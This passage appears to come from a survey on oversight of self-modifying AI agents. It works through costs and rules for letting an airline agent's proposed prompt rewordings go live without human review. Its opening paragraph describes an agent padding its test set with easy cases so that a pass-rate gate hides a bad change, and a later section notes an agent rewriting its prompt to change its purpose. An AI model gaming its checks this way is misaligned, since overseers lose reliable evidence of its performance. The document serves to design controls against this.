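The survey proposes that a system's evaluator may change only by addition, with human oversight. A person should approve each test case that the agent suggests, because even additions can weaken a gate based on the average pass rate. Suppose the test set has 100 cases and a bad change lowers the pass rate from 90% to 80%. If the agent had first added 100 easy cases that every version passes, the same change would lower the rate only from 95% to 90%. So the gate should also compare versions on the original cases.

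Logging belongs in the core because the other tests depend on it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes an architecture that records every self-modification in the log. People can copy a run at the point where the agent proposed a change, apply the change in the copy and compare it with the original. Reducing the logging would destroy the evidence for this comparison, while increasing it could store passport numbers that nobody needs. If engineers want more detail while the agent diagnoses a fault, they can grant a separate permission for extra logging that expires after an hour.

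### The price of one lever

Wang and Qi tested prompt edits on an airline agent, so their figures can give a rough price for the wording lever. Suppose the agent proposes 40 rewordings a week and 20% of them are bad. If the checker passes 10% of the bad ones, 0.8 bad changes go live in an average week. If each runs for two hours and alters 17% of outcomes, the weekly total is

$$\underbrace{40 \times 0.20 \times 0.10}_{0.8 \text{ bad changes}} \times \underbrace{2 \times 50}_{100 \text{ tasks}} \times 0.17 = 13.6 \text{ altered outcomes}$$

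Alternatively, a person could also review all 40 proposals. Assume each review takes 15 minutes at $60 an hour, the reviewer catches half of the bad changes the checker passed, and an altered outcome costs $30 on average. Review also delays the good changes. If together they raise the success rate by half a percentage point a week and each waits a day, the airline loses 0.5% of 1,200 tasks, or six successful outcomes.

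| Weekly cost | Automatic | With review of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | $0 | $600 |
| Outcomes altered by bad changes | 13.6, or $408 | 6.8, or $204 |
| Successes lost by waiting | $0 | 6, or $180 |
| Total | $408 | $984 |

Both arrangements also need a regular comparison with the frozen baseline, so the cost of that comparison doesn't affect the choice. The checker's running cost hardly matters either. Tayebati and colleagues spent about $127 more on their agents with the harness than on those without it, or roughly six cents for each of the 2,306 proposals the harness handled.

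With these numbers, review would pay only if an altered outcome cost more than $750, perhaps the price of a missed long-haul flight. If the reviewer caught every bad change, the threshold would be $79. The airline should therefore find out how many bad changes its reviewers catch before it decides whether review is worth the money.

The borrowed figures are uncertain. Wang and Qi's 17% includes outcomes that improved, so counting the full 17% as losses probably overstates the harm. Their 10% applies to verdicts on single conversations, not on whole changes, and could be as high as 37%. At that rate, automatic approval would alter 50 outcomes a week and the two arrangements would cost nearly the same. The 20% is a guess. Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected 46% of proposals, though some of those may have been harmless. At 46%, about 31 outcomes would change each week and automatic approval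 would still cost less.

### Where the verdict flips

Review becomes the better option when bad changes alter more than 52 outcomes a week. With a 10% false-admit rate, this happens when a fault takes more than about 7.6 hours to notice. If faults are noticed in two hours, it happens when the false-admit rate exceeds 38%. The table shows how the two limits depend on each other. Its last column gives the number of separate bad changes a checker would have to catch without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-admit rate is below the limit.

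| Time to notice and undo a fault | Outcomes altered per week at a 10% false-admit rate | Highest false-admit rate at which automatic approval is cheaper | Bad changes to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 14 | 38% | 7 |
| 8 hours | 54 | 9.6% | 30 |
| 1 day | 163 | 3.2% | 93 |
| 1 week | 1,142 | 0.46% | 657 |

At eight bad proposals a week, the airline could collect seven in a few days, but collecting 657 would take more than a year and a half. For a change like this one, noticing faults sooner is usually easier than proving that the checker almost never makes a mistake.

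Two hours is a demanding target, however. The agent handles 100 tasks in that time, enough to detect a fall of about 13 points in the success rate. Detecting a six-point fall takes nearly eight hours, and by then automatic approval no longer has an advantage. The airline can meet the target only for rules whose violations show up directly. For example, a program can search the bookings database for flight changes that have no recorded confirmation, and it would find the first one within minutes.

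The agent may reword the rules on fees, confirmations and identity checks without approval, because the database records whether it followed them. A person should approve any rewording of a rule about tone, because the database doesn't record whether the agent followed it.

The longer changes wait for review, the stronger the case for approving them automatically. Wang and colleagues report that manual prompt development for one line of business at LinkedIn could take weeks per iteration, though this included writing the prompts. If the airline's proposals waited a week for approval instead of a day, the airline would lose 42 successes a week to the delay, and automatic approval would lose fewer successes than review as long as faults were noticed within about 18 hours.

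The error budget limits the agent to 20 changes between reviews. If the checker rejects 21% of good changes, as Wang and Qi's judge did with good conversations, about 26 of the 40 proposals go live each week. The agent then reaches the limit after a little over five days and has to wait for a review.

### How a lever becomes automatic

Wording changes should start under human approval. For the first four weeks, the checker records a verdict on every proposal, but a person decides. Each week, the airline also plants eight rewordings it knows are bad among the real proposals.

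*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends periodic planted checks because a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading. For the airline, planted changes also measure how well the checker works without relying on a reviewer who misses half of the faults. They test the rest of the gate too. In Tayebati and colleagues' airline runs, the limit on replay length was set in agent turns but the benchmark counted messages, so many replays ended before the relevant behaviour appeared. A planted fault that passed could have revealed this.

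A checker whose actual false-admit rate is 10% would miss about three of the 32 planted changes. Missing three would put the upper limit for its rate at about 22%, which is good enough if the airline notices faults within two hours but not if it takes eight. The planted changes should resemble real proposals, because a checker that catches crude faults may still miss subtle ones.

Weber and Taneja propose a more general rule for promotion. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into windows and calculate the share that needed a human correction:

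$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if a person corrected output $x$ and 0 otherwise. The skill moves up a level if this rate is lower than three windows earlier and below a fixed limit, if enough outputs pass an automatic quality score (where one exists), and if a person authorises the move. Taken literally, the rule would never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall. A fixed limit on its own would avoid this. The authors work for a company that builds such a system, and their small pilot tested output quality under changing requests, not the promotion rule.

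A person should sign each promotion, but a program can withdraw it. *The Agentic Company OS* uses this arrangement. No language model can write to the record of how far the company trusts a skill, a simple program may lower the trust level after a severe failure, and only a person may raise it. For the wording lever, a demotion is fairly harmless because the current prompt keeps running. But it adds ten hours of reading a week, so the airline needs someone who can take that on at short notice.

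### What takes automatic status away

A type of change is automated on the basis of its track record, which was built with a particular checker, mix of tasks and rate of mistakes. If any of these three changes, that type of change should require human approval again.

A new model behind the checker is the easiest case to detect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them. Applied literally, this would cancel the airline's permission every time a rule was reworded. The fingerprint should instead cover the things that the measurement depended on and that the lever doesn't change, such as the checker's model, prompt and settings. After an upgrade, the airline reruns the labelled cases and planted changes before restoring automatic approval.

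A change in the task mix is harder to see. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the checker passes 6% of bad changes to ordinary booking rules and 50% of bad changes to the rules for cancelled flights. If one bad change in ten concerns cancelled flights, the checker passes about 10% of bad changes overall. If a week of snowstorms raises the share concerning cancelled flights to 60%, it passes 32%. A wrong answer about a cancelled flight probably also costs more than $30. The airline could suspend the lever whenever the share of cancelled-flight conversations leaves its usual range. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes requiring developers to renew certificates issued by an outside body when the agent or its operating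 environment changes.

A missed fault needs a careful definition. At the rates above, at least one bad change gets through in 57% of weeks, so suspending the lever each time would amount to never automating it. Weber and Taneja also demote a skill according to its rate of corrections, so that ordinary noise doesn't move it back and forth. The airline could suspend the lever in either of two situations:

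- Three or more bad changes go live in one week, which would happen in only about 4% of weeks if the false-admit rate were still 10%.
- A single fault runs for longer than the stated two hours, because the price of the lever depended on that time.

In both situations, people should look for the cause, add the missed cases to the test set and collect a new record before anyone signs again. Khan and Kumar K S propose the same kind of automatic demotion for coding agents, separately for each class of task, but they haven't tested it.

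### Two verdicts that designers would dispute

Wang and Qi's platform lets both prompt edits and skill edits go live without human review if someone has measured the checker's performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a person review new skills, and it classes agents that edit their own prompts as "research capabilities, not production features". It rates prompt edits as riskier than skill edits, which is the reverse of the order in the airline's verdicts.

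The disagreement over prompt wording is partly about how much of the prompt the agent can change. An agent that can rewrite its whole prompt can change its own purpose, so the guide's caution is reasonable there. The airline's agent can only reword a few rules, and a database shows when those rules are broken. A cautious designer could still object that a reworded fee rule may affect unrelated conversations, since the edits in Wang and Qi's test altered outcomes in about one task in six. A designer who allows such edits has to believe that these side effects are mostly small or that the later review will find them. LinkedIn's experience offers some support for automatic prompt changes, but its live experiment lasted only two weeks.

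For new skills, the dispute is whether limits belong in the skill or in the tools it calls. The airline requires approval because its email tool accepts any number of messages. A designer who trusted tool limits would cap the tool at one message per passenger per day and a few hundred in total, and let the agent write email skills without approval. That would prevent a mass mailing, but a skill could still send a few hundred passengers the wrong departure time before anyone noticed.
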